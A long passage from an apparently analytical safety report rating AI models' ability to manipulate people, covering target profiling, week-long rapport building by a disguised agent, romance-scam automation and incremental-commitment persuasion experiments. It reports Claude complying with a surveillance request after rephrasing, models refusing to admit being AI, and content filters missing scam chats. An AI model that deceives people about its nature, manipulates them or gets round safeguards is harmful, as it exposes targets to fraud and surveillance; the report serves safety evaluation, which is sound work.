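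This case covers both judgements, since the operator looked for people with both possible access to the units and reasons to help. But Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed, and nobody compared Claude's scores with how the candidates responded. A model can confidently rank people by approachability and still do no better than chance.

In other cases, Claude mainly saved labour. An operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used it to profile 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. One operator in China used it instead of a team of analysts to compile files on religious leaders, each with a standard entry for leverage over the person. An Iranian group profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from a list it already had. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jacob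 Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. Michael Flossman of OpenAI similarly described "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in remarks reported by WPTV.

That conclusion may be too reassuring. With a cheap, instant translator, an operator who doesn't know Arabic can run an operation that would otherwise need another person. The companies also see what users type but seldom what happens afterwards, and they cannot see operators who run downloadable models on their own computers.

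Safeguards stopped some of this work, though a refusal doesn't show that the model was unable to do the task. Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. In a separate Chinese surveillance case, Claude first refused a request but, after the user rephrased it, complied and named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

### Rating

Current models deserve a high rating for finding and profiling people who may have useful access. The evidence is moderately strong. Experiments with known answers show that models can identify people and collect facts about them, and the threat reports describe operators using models for this purpose. Picking out the right insider from a whole organisation remains untested. A developer could not credibly base an inability argument on a model's failure to find possible targets.

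The rating for judging who is open to an approach is "unproven", and the evidence is weak. Models can infer some personality traits, but no published result shows that they can predict who would accept a risky request. The lack of such a result doesn't mean they can't, especially if a model can send harmless messages to hundreds of people and see who answers.

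## Building trust over days and weeks

Once someone answers, a manipulator has to keep them answering. This takes rapport, a felt bond of liking, understanding and trust. The closest test of whether a language model can build rapport over more than one conversation comes from research on romance-baiting fraud, in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

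For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked in this fraud. They also had a disguised AI agent spend a week trying to win the trust of volunteers.

### Trust as factory work

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Crime syndicates had put 115 of the insiders to work as low-level scammers in compounds in Southeast Asia, and most of these 115 were trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

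The fraud has three phases, which Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook phase, workers message large numbers of strangers, find out who has money and seems lonely or eager to talk, and drop everyone else. In the Line phase, which takes weeks or months, they become part of the target's daily routine and gradually bring up their own supposed success as investors. In the Sinker phase, the target puts money into a fraudulent platform that displays impressive gains and often allows a few small withdrawals. The workers then press the target to invest more, and demand invented fees if the target tries to take the money out.

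An intelligence officer would recognise most of this, but not how the syndicates divide the work. The researchers reconstructed the structure of one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% of whom worked on the Hook and Line phases. The other 13% ran the business, laundered the money, maintained the technology and carried out the Sinker phase. Insiders from other operations also said that low-level workers had to pass a target to someone senior once they had won the target's trust. The paper's abstract applies the 87% figure to scam labour in general, although it comes from that single operation.

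While the CIA prizes its "natural recruiters", the scam syndicates treat winning a person's confidence as routine work that newcomers can learn from scripts in a few weeks, and they save their best people for taking the money. A manipulator therefore doesn't seem to need an inborn gift to win enough trust to take someone's savings. The syndicates' workers do have an advantage over a case officer, since they can abandon anyone who responds slowly or asks too many questions.

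From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use a model to answer several targets at once. Nobody described an AI agent handling the whole Line phase alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a model.

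That obstacle may not last. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a synthetic online environment and compared the cost with that of human labour in scam centres. The most advanced models' safeguards held, and very small models could not run the scam independently. But medium-sized models that anyone can download ran it for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. A simulation can measure cost fairly well but can't show how real people would respond.

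News reports suggest that automation has advanced since the interviews. *Four days to make victims fall in love*, an Associated Press investigation (Kinetz, 2026), describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker in Myanmar who was given four days per victim. He said he typically chatted with more than 100 people at a time, using software built on American AI models, and his records listed some 50,000 targets in a month. A twelve-hour shift divided among 100 people leaves about seven minutes for each, so the software presumably handled much of the chatting. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that Anthropic found fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. These numbers don't show how many of the people reached came to trust the worker or persona they were chatting with.

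### A week with a disguised agent

Earlier tests of rapport were much shorter. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, had people chat with Google's Gemini 1.0 models and then rate whether they felt a connection and would talk again. Across all their tests, which also covered areas such as hacking, they found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. But a pleasant conversation with a chatbot is a weak substitute for a relationship, and the models they tested are now very old.

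Gressel and colleagues told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text each of two new partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a university staff member. The other was an AI agent, which the volunteers learned only after the week was over. Both partners followed a similar seven-day agenda based on scammers' training material, but kept the conversation friendly instead of romantic. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress.

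People would soon have recognised a chatbot that only replied, and always instantly. The researchers therefore built software around two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The software summarised each day's conversation so that the agent could draw on it later, and controlled the timing and style of messages to resemble ordinary texting. After long silences, it checked whether the person seemed open to more conversation and, if so, had the agent write first. Because people designed both the software and the agenda, the trial tested whether a model could build rapport but not whether it could plan a relationship by itself.

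On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, 46% installed the app that the AI agent recommended and 18% installed the one that the human recommended. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted each partner. The AI agent scored higher overall (p = 0.007), and its lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004). Its lead on reliability, the other half of the questionnaire, was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

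Participants sent the agent 70 to 80% of their messages. Some praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". A few wondered whether it was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. The agent once forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself a second time, but participants accepted simple excuses for such lapses. This is some evidence that a model can also calm suspicion, although the participants had little reason to be suspicious, since they had no money at stake and the researchers had led them to expect two people.

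### Ten installations against four

With 22 participants, 46% is ten people and 18% is four. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at roughly 27 to 65% for the AI agent and 7 to 39% for the human partners.

Overlapping intervals don't settle the matter, because the same people dealt with both partners. Only those who installed one app and not the other can show which partner was more persuasive. If *c* people installed only the human partner's app, then *c* + 6 installed only the AI agent's. Suppose that the partner made no difference, so that each of these people was equally likely to choose either app. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is then

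*c* = 0: 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

*c* = 1: 2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ ≈ 0.07

and it keeps rising with *c*. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in installations significant but do not report how many people installed both apps. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference is significant only if everyone who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI agent's.

The AI and human conditions also differed in ways other than the partner. The AI agent recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers have months of practice and are desperate to succeed because of the threats they live under. The trial therefore can't show that an AI agent would outperform an experienced fraudster.

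Of the 32 people who enrolled, ten withdrew, for reasons such as lack of time or interest. The researchers treat the withdrawals as unrelated to the study, but a manipulator has to keep people interested, so some may have been failures of rapport. Counting all ten as refusing both requests would lower the rates to 31% and 13%. Those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, so the trial also couldn't test whether the agent could hold the attention of someone free to ignore it.

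When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias. That could explain why participants felt they should have known, but not why they were right, since random guessing would do this well less than once in 10,000 tries. The participants must have noticed real differences without thinking to interpret them. A simple warning that one partner might be a machine could therefore have changed the result considerably.

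However, both models date from before mid-2025, and their successors are much more capable, so a repeat of the trial today would probably be harder on the human partners. Even so, the existing result supports only the conclusion that, over a week of texting, an AI agent that passes for human can win at least as much trust as a briefly trained person, and that some people will then do it a small favour.

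### Partners labelled as AI

An AI agent posing as a person is mainly a misuse concern. A misaligned assistant would usually deal with people who know it is an AI, so it matters how much of the effect remains when they know.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) varied the partner and the label separately. They had 492 German university students take turns answering questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. Some students got small talk, while others got more personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory was. The partner's answers came either from real students or from characters invented by PaLM 2, an early Google model. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of increasingly overlapping circles.

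When participants believed their partner was human, average closeness after the personal questions was 4.48 with the AI and 3.85 with real students. Small talk produced no significant difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Kleinert and colleagues note that a human takes a risk by telling a stranger about a painful memory, but a model can invent one without that risk.

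The label "AI" reduced average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI wrote the answers. Participants who thought they were dealing with an AI also wrote less, but they still felt about one point closer to their partner at the end than at the beginning. The paper's full title says the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is stronger than the evidence supports, because the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155).

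Both kinds of answer were written before the experiment began, so no partner responded to anything a participant wrote. The experiment measured how people react to confiding text from a stranger, and the text came from only six human and six AI partners. A human who could listen and adapt might do better, and so might a newer model.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, told them which it was, and had them text live for five minutes. People rated the AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) above a human only if they had said they would prefer an AI. An automated analysis found the AI's replies equally empathetic whichever partner people had preferred, so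 the difference lay in how people received them.

Between 63% and 76% of participants in the three experiments chose the AI, mostly because they expected it to judge them less. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found the opposite preference.

Shi and colleagues suggest this is because people in that study exchanged only one message, so the fear of a stranger's judgement mattered less. In any case, most users of an AI assistant resemble the people who chose an AI and got one, the group that rated it best.

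People may trust an AI less when money is involved. In an experiment described in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), 3,552 people played economic games, including one that measures trust. They trusted and cooperated less when they knew the other player was a language model.

These findings give anyone who misuses a model a reason to hide that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues told three commercial models to keep up a human persona, then asked whether they were AIs. In 300 attempts, no model disclosed that it was. Three commercial content filters also flagged none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, because they screened for hostile or openly fraudulent messages and most of the messages in these conversations were friendly.

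### Weeks with a companion

People's feelings about a chatbot can change a good deal after the first conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. In it, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.

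At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. People's sense that the chatbot understood them also declined, by 1.7 points a week across all versions and somewhat faster for the warm ones. Yet they became sadder about the conversations ending, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

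Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they found in 23% of participants. This would be a mixed result for a manipulator, because someone who would miss a chatbot has a reason to come back but may not trust it with anything important. Full rapport includes feeling understood, and that feeling weakened.

Moderately warm versions of the chatbot produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. Memory of earlier conversations made surprisingly little difference to most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. An agent disguised as a person probably needs memory more, because people forgive a chatbot for forgetting yesterday's conversation more readily than they forgive a friend. Across all versions, participants were fairly comfortable telling the chatbot personal things, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100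 on average. An assistant could therefore learn a lot about its users without trying hard to charm them.

Another experiment measured whether people come back without being asked, which is a better sign of rapport than a rating. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers had 296 new university students spend two weeks texting another student, talking to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, or writing a one-sentence diary. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% in each of the other two groups. Students with a human partner were the most likely to continue after the study ended.

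The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were less likely to show empathy in return. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to give it. This may help explain why the disguised agent did so well with Gressel and colleagues' volunteers, who believed they had made a friend who would care about their replies.

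A larger study found that personal conversations with AI can even make people lonelier. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes how French adults were asked to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days. Compared with a control group, they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which covers the same study of 12,365 people, reports that they still found the conversations pleasant. The conversations produced a little of the isolation that groomers seek, although nobody intended it.

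Some people form strong bonds with an AI they know is an AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika's users had sought out a companion, so their attachment is weak evidence of how an average employee would come to feel about a workplace assistant. But a manipulator who can choose among thousands of users needs only a few who are unusually attached. In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

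### What practitioners call uniquely human

There is now strong evidence that a bond does not require real feeling on both sides, contrary to one version of the SCSP report's claim that algorithms cannot build deep trust. Kleinert and colleagues found that the AI created more closeness than humans did, with the largest advantage in emotional conversations. They had predicted the opposite because many people consider emotion uniquely human.

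*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* summarises a well-known psychological model of intimacy, in which people feel close to someone whose response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. This closeness depends on how the response comes across, so real feeling may be unnecessary. The workers in the scam compounds, for example, don't love the targets whose trust they gain.

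The practitioners have a better case when it comes to danger. Victims of romance-baiting can lose everything they own, but they don't see the danger because their trust makes them think they are making a good investment. A source usually knows that prison or execution is possible and has to accept the risk anyway. The officer therefore has to be more than a good listener, and the source must be confident that the officer is competent, will keep the secret and can get the source out if something goes wrong. In Gressel and colleagues' trial, the AI agent's lead over the human partners was least certain on this kind of trust, since its scores for reliability and for trust in online communication were not significantly higher than theirs. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

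No experiment could ethically ask people to risk their lives for a chatbot, so this part of the claim will probably remain untested until a real case comes to light. The professional experience behind the claim predates machines that could hold a conversation. No one has tested whether an AI agent can keep a person's trust for a year, or through a betrayal or a serious mistake.

Many of the harms that a safety case must cover are closer to fraud than to espionage. An employee who shares a password with a helpful assistant may see it as a small breach of the rules, and would not need the courage that a source in Moscow did.

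### Rating

Current models deserve a high rating for building rapport by text over several days with someone who believes the model is human. The evidence is moderately strong. The only week-long trial was small and flawed, but it and the larger experiment by Kleinert and colleagues both found that an AI can create at least as much closeness as a person. Both studies used models that are now out of date. A developer could not credibly argue that a model is incapable of sustained manipulation because it cannot build rapport.

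An assistant that people know to be an AI rates medium, and the evidence is moderately strong. People confide in it and some grow attached, but on average they feel less close to it than to a human and are less likely to stay in contact.

The rating is "unproven" for winning the kind of trust that leads someone to accept a known and serious danger. There is almost no direct evidence either way, so a developer who relied on this limit in a safety case would be relying on the practitioners' intuition.

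## From small requests to large ones

After winning someone's trust, case officers and groomers start with requests that hardly seem worth refusing and work up to larger ones, because most people would refuse a dangerous request from a friend they met three weeks ago. A person who has done a small favour may begin to see themselves as someone who does such favours, and may feel they owe it to the other person to be consistent. Refusing also becomes harder, as in Burkett's example of the internal telephone directory, especially if the first favour broke a rule.

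For sixty years, psychologists have studied the change in self-image and the wish to be consistent. They have not put volunteers in a position where the first favour could ruin them, so the research covers only part of what keeps a real source agreeing to larger requests.

### The foot-in-the-door effect

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, named the foot-in-the-door effect after the salesman's trick of keeping a door from closing. In their first experiment, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the cupboards in the house to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. The researchers recorded only whether the women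 agreed and never sent the men.

In the second experiment, a stranger asked householders to put up a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front garden. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks before. Even among people who had only signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, almost half agreed. They owed the second visitor nothing, so Freedman and Fraser suggested that the first act had changed how people saw themselves.

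Later experiments found a much weaker effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984), a meta-analysis, put the correlation between making a small request first and getting a yes to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. On the same scale, the soap experiment comes out at about 0.32. If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 58.5% agree after a small request and 41.5% without one. The ratio of the odds is then

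(0.585 / 0.415) / (0.415 / 0.585) ≈ 2

so the small request roughly doubles the odds of a yes.

The meta-analysis also found that the technique works only when people regard the cause as good, and that its effect depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, a study of support for blood donation, gives the usual explanation, which is that people feel committed by a first act if they believe they were free to refuse and had no reason to agree except goodwill. Researchers have not replicated the effect consistently, and a token act can also make people less likely to agree to a larger request if they feel they have already done enough.

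This makes the paid consulting report commissioned through LinkedIn a poor example of the foot-in-the-door effect, despite the resemblance. Someone who earns a good fee for a harmless report has an obvious reason to write it, so they need not infer anything about their own character. If they go on to supply secrets, dependence on the income and fear of exposure may explain it better than a changed self-image. The need for a good cause is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a manipulator can present a betrayal as a moral duty. An employee might help an AI system for reasons they consider admirable.

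Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that the record is uneven because a small request sets off several psychological processes at once. Some, such as the wish to be consistent, make a second yes more likely. Reactance, the resentment people feel when someone seems to be pushing them, makes it less likely. The result depends on which processes the situation brings out.

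Whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one can depend on when the second request comes and who makes it. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made the larger request either immediately or two days later, and had either the same person or a different one make it. Three of the four combinations raised agreement compared with making only the large request. When the same person asked for more immediately, agreement fell below that baseline. A chatbot that moves from a small favour to a large one in a single conversation matches that last combination, though it could easily wait two days.

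The technique also works better on some people than on others. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless and telephoned a few days later about a food drive. The usual effect appeared in students with a clear sense of who they were, but not in the others. This fits the self-image explanation and contradicts the popular idea that people unsure of themselves are always the easiest to lead.

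People can find it hard to refuse even a first request. In the first experiment in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, 80% of participants who were told they had the right to refuse a request still complied. Another group was also told how to phrase a refusal. They felt freer to say no, but 70% complied, and in a sample of 174 the difference in compliance could be due to chance. People may find it easier to refuse an AI, because many expect it to judge them less than a person would. Incremental commitment would then work less well for an openly artificial assistant, but none of these experiments used one.

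People also don't always do what they agree to do. The reverse technique starts with an outrageous request and retreats to a moderate one. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports that the technique has a correlation of 0.14 with verbal agreement and only 0.08 with action. The two figures come from partly different sets of experiments, so the gap is approximate. A safety team that counts promises would still probably overestimate what a model can get people to do.

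### Agreement in principle, then money

Akbulut and colleagues measured what people did after a conversation as well as what they believed. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards with arguments for one side. They could then make two commitments, one in principle, such as signing a petition, and one involving some of their bonus for taking part, which was usually worth a few dollars or less.

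| Domain | Beliefs | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Moved more by AI than by cards | Signing a petition: more common with AI | Donating to a campaign group: no significant difference |
| Finance | Moved more by AI than by cards | Seeing a financial adviser: no significant difference | Investing a bonus: more common with AI |
| Health | Mixed results | Seeing a health adviser: no significant difference | Paying for a trial of a supplement: no significant difference |

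The AI increased only one kind of financial commitment, an investment that participants believed might double their stake. They were trying to make money rather than give it up. In the two domains where participants would spend the money or give it away, the AI had no detectable advantage over a set of cards.

The health result may be due more to the cards than to the model. The health cards took the form of focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because of its safeguards.

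Across countries, too, more action did not always go with more belief change. Indian participants were more likely than the others to make both kinds of commitment on health and public policy, although their existing beliefs strengthened less.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions that gave the model the same hidden goal. One told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency, while the other told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one such tactic under the first set and 8.8% under the second. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people made either commitment in any domain.

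Participants changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed more to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Still, a developer can't estimate how dangerous a model is by counting its manipulative messages, because a model that rarely uses such tactics may be just as effective as one that uses them often.

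Although the commitments grew more serious, the studies did not test incremental commitment. Everyone received both requests, so no group was asked only for money. The model only argued about a policy, a fund or a supplement, and the studies' own pages then asked people to act.

### When the model does the asking

Hackenburg and colleagues did have a model ask for donations, and it raised more than professional canvassers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants gave about 7 pence more on average after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after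 talking to the AI.

Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts. It raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and the average gift among donors was 13 pence higher. Larger gifts are as useful to a fundraiser as new donors, but the 6-point difference is more relevant to a recruiter who needs a yes from someone who would otherwise say no.

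This result is compatible with the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which found no effect on donations. In those studies, the model discussed the policy but did not have to argue for donating, and it was compared with a set of one-sided arguments instead of an unrelated chat. The comparison suggests that making a request is a distinct skill, and that a test will not measure it if the request appears only on a web page.

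Participants also rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on a 100-point measure of commitment escalation, the feeling that the other party had led them from one commitment to the next. This is weak evidence that the AI did lead them this way, because it had no instructions to use that method and participants rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had influenced them. Many may therefore simply have been describing a conversation that had convinced them.

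About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and another chance to donate. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. If the first gift had made people see themselves as donors, those who had met the AI should have been a little more generous the second time. The researchers could have missed a small difference, and nobody had kept in touch with the participants in the meantime. But the effect of agreeing once doesn't seem to last for months without further contact. In the debating and canvassing experiments, the AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

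### Eight weeks of unasked-for argument

More contact did not help in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Eight weeks of covert argument about a basic income moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21. On their finer scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

However, users saw very little persuasive text. The chatbot mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, using about 54 words each time. Over eight weeks, users it was meant to persuade to support a basic income had three such conversations on average, and those it was meant to turn against the idea had fewer than two. A typical user therefore read perhaps 130 words on the subject in two months, compared with 212 in one sitting in the open conversation.

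The number of words read cannot be the whole explanation, because the covert group read more than half as many words but moved only a tenth as far. Even among users who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. It was about twice that for people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, which suggests that the effect of a passing remark fades within days. But that comparison was not randomised, because it depends on what users chose to talk about.

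Covert influence had a clear effect when the conversation was about the target subject from the start, so secrecy was not the main obstacle either. During the four weeks before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Some unknowingly got a version instructed to present social media favourably. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

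The experiment is therefore evidence against one kind of sustained influence, in which a familiar assistant drops unrequested hints and waits for them to add up. It also shows that familiarity alone doesn't make such hints powerful. Users' trust in the chatbot had grown slightly over the first month, but those who trusted it did not move significantly further than those who didn't. The result provides very little evidence about a recruiter who chooses the subject and makes a series of small requests.

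A broader argument is that laboratory persuasion fails outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use these models, yet there is no sign of large-scale persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about elections, where success should show up in polls and votes, but a weaker reason to dismiss manipulation of individuals, because a clerk who has done something shameful for a friendly stranger has good reason to keep quiet about it.

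### A ladder that the model plans

No published experiment appears to have let a model plan its own series of requests over several days and then carry it out with real people. In the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, the agent waited until the last day to ask people to install an app, but the researchers had written the agenda.

The closest test took place within single conversations, in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In one of the eight strategies, the model sought gradually larger commitments. It tried to get participants to agree on shared values, then state an intention, then make an explicit pledge before they reached the real petition. This raised signing by 20.6 percentage points. A version that could choose among all the strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

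Models can therefore follow a ladder of increasing requests when told to, and they do at least as well when they choose their own methods. But the ladder did hardly better than the other strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and even the least effective strategy raised it by 16.2. The earlier steps were also only verbal. Participants did nothing that required any sacrifice until the end, and the whole process took about seven minutes.

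Some researchers have begun to study the choices that such planning would require. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a donation game in which the model privately picks a strategy before each reply, such as giving a reason, appealing to emotion or asking what the other player thinks. The model plans from one message to the next towards a single request for up to $2, the size of which is fixed in advance.

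A real ladder requires a judgement about the size of each step, because every step is also a chance to lose the target. Suppose that 1% of people would agree to a large request if someone made it outright. With five steps, each accepted by 60% of those who took the previous one, the share who reach the top is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or eight times as many. If only 35% accept each step, the share falls to about 0.5%, and the manipulator would have done better to ask at once. The break-even point is about 40% per step. These numbers are invented, but they show what a test would have to find out: whether a model can make the steps small enough to keep people without taking so many that they lose interest or start to wonder.

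*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could make participants less confident of their political views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. This raises another doubt, because a recruiter has to both loosen an old loyalty and then reinforce a new one. The finding may not generalize, since Gemini did strengthen existing beliefs about investments and policies in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, at least compared with cards.

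### From a petition to a betrayal

Nobody has tested the pitch, the step that matters most to a safety case, because no experiment can ethically ask for a crime or a betrayal. The evidence has to come from requests involving petitions, small donations and harmless apps, and it can overstate or understate how often the pitch would succeed.

The clearest reason to expect AI persuasion to work less well for serious requests is that people resist making sacrifices. In the first of the petition experiments, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points but donations by only 4.9% of the bonus. When participants could earn money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times, the AI increased clicks by 2.3, and that effect was no longer significant once the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. These results suggest that the effect shrinks as requests demand more, but their units differ,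 so nobody can extrapolate from them to treason.

The AI also mainly influenced people who already supported the cause, getting them to act more than it got opponents to change sides. This could help a recruiter whose target is already sympathetic, but most employees do not want to hand over their company's secrets.

An effect measured in percentage points on an easy request also doesn't transfer to a hard one. If half of people would agree to something anyway, doubling the odds raises agreement from 50% to 67%. If one person in a thousand would agree, the same doubling adds only one more per thousand. It would be a serious mistake to infer from a 20-point effect on petitions that 20% of employees would commit a crime.

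There are equally good reasons to expect more. The experiments gave the model a few minutes with a stranger picked at random, whereas a manipulator can choose the target, spend months on the relationship and lie freely. Victims of romance-baiting fraud hand over their savings, so trust combined with gradually larger requests can lead to very large sacrifices, at least when people run the operation and the victim expects a profit. A manipulator who approaches thousands of people may also be satisfied if one more person in a thousand complies.

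The target also responds to how serious a request looks, and a very harmful request can look minor, as when a helpful assistant asks an employee for a password. Low-stakes experiments are fairly good evidence about requests of this kind, but poor evidence about requests that the target recognises as a crime or a betrayal. A safety case should therefore sort dangerous requests by how they would look to the target, and use the petition and donation results only for those that would look harmless.

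Researchers could narrow the gap without hurting anyone. They could give participants something to lose, such as a £50 bonus, or a duty to teammates in a game that they would feel bad about breaking. One group would spend two weeks with a model that plans its own series of requests. Another would have just as much friendly contact but get only the final request, to help show whether a success might be due to the series of requests or to the friendship. The test would still fall far short of espionage, but it would be closer to it than a seven-minute conversation is.

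### Rating

Current models rate medium for incremental commitment within one conversation, and the evidence is moderately strong. They can lead people through a series of small verbal commitments to a real act, but the series has shown no clear advantage over other ways of asking. The rating for incremental commitment over days or weeks is "unproven". Sixty years of research on people suggests that small first requests help a little under the right conditions, but nobody has tested whether a model can create those conditions.

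The pitch rates high for requests that seem small and harmless, and the evidence is strong because thousands of people signed real petitions or gave away real money. A developer could not credibly claim that a model cannot get people to do small things. For requests that the target knows to be dangerous or wrong, the pitch rates "unproven" and the evidence is very weak. A safety case that depends on people refusing such requests relies on employees' good sense. The company can support that good sense with rules and second approvals, but has not measured it.

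## Handling a person after they have agreed

When a source agrees to help, the officer has secured only their willingness that day. Getting useful information for years depends on what happens next. Burkett groups most of this later work into a single step called handling and training. That step contains at least six jobs, and a handler could be good at one and bad at another, so it is too broad to test as one skill.

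| Job | How failure would show |
|---|---|
| Giving tasks the person can do | The source does nothing, misunderstands, or tries something beyond their access and attracts attention |
| Checking that what comes back is true | The handler pays for invented or worthless material |
| Steadying the person under fear or guilt | The source goes quiet, gets careless or confesses |
| Paying or rewarding them | The source complains, demands more, or spends money they can't explain |
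| Keeping the matter secret | A colleague, relative or investigator finds out |
| Ending or transferring the relationship | The source won't work with a successor, or reports the old handler out of resentment |

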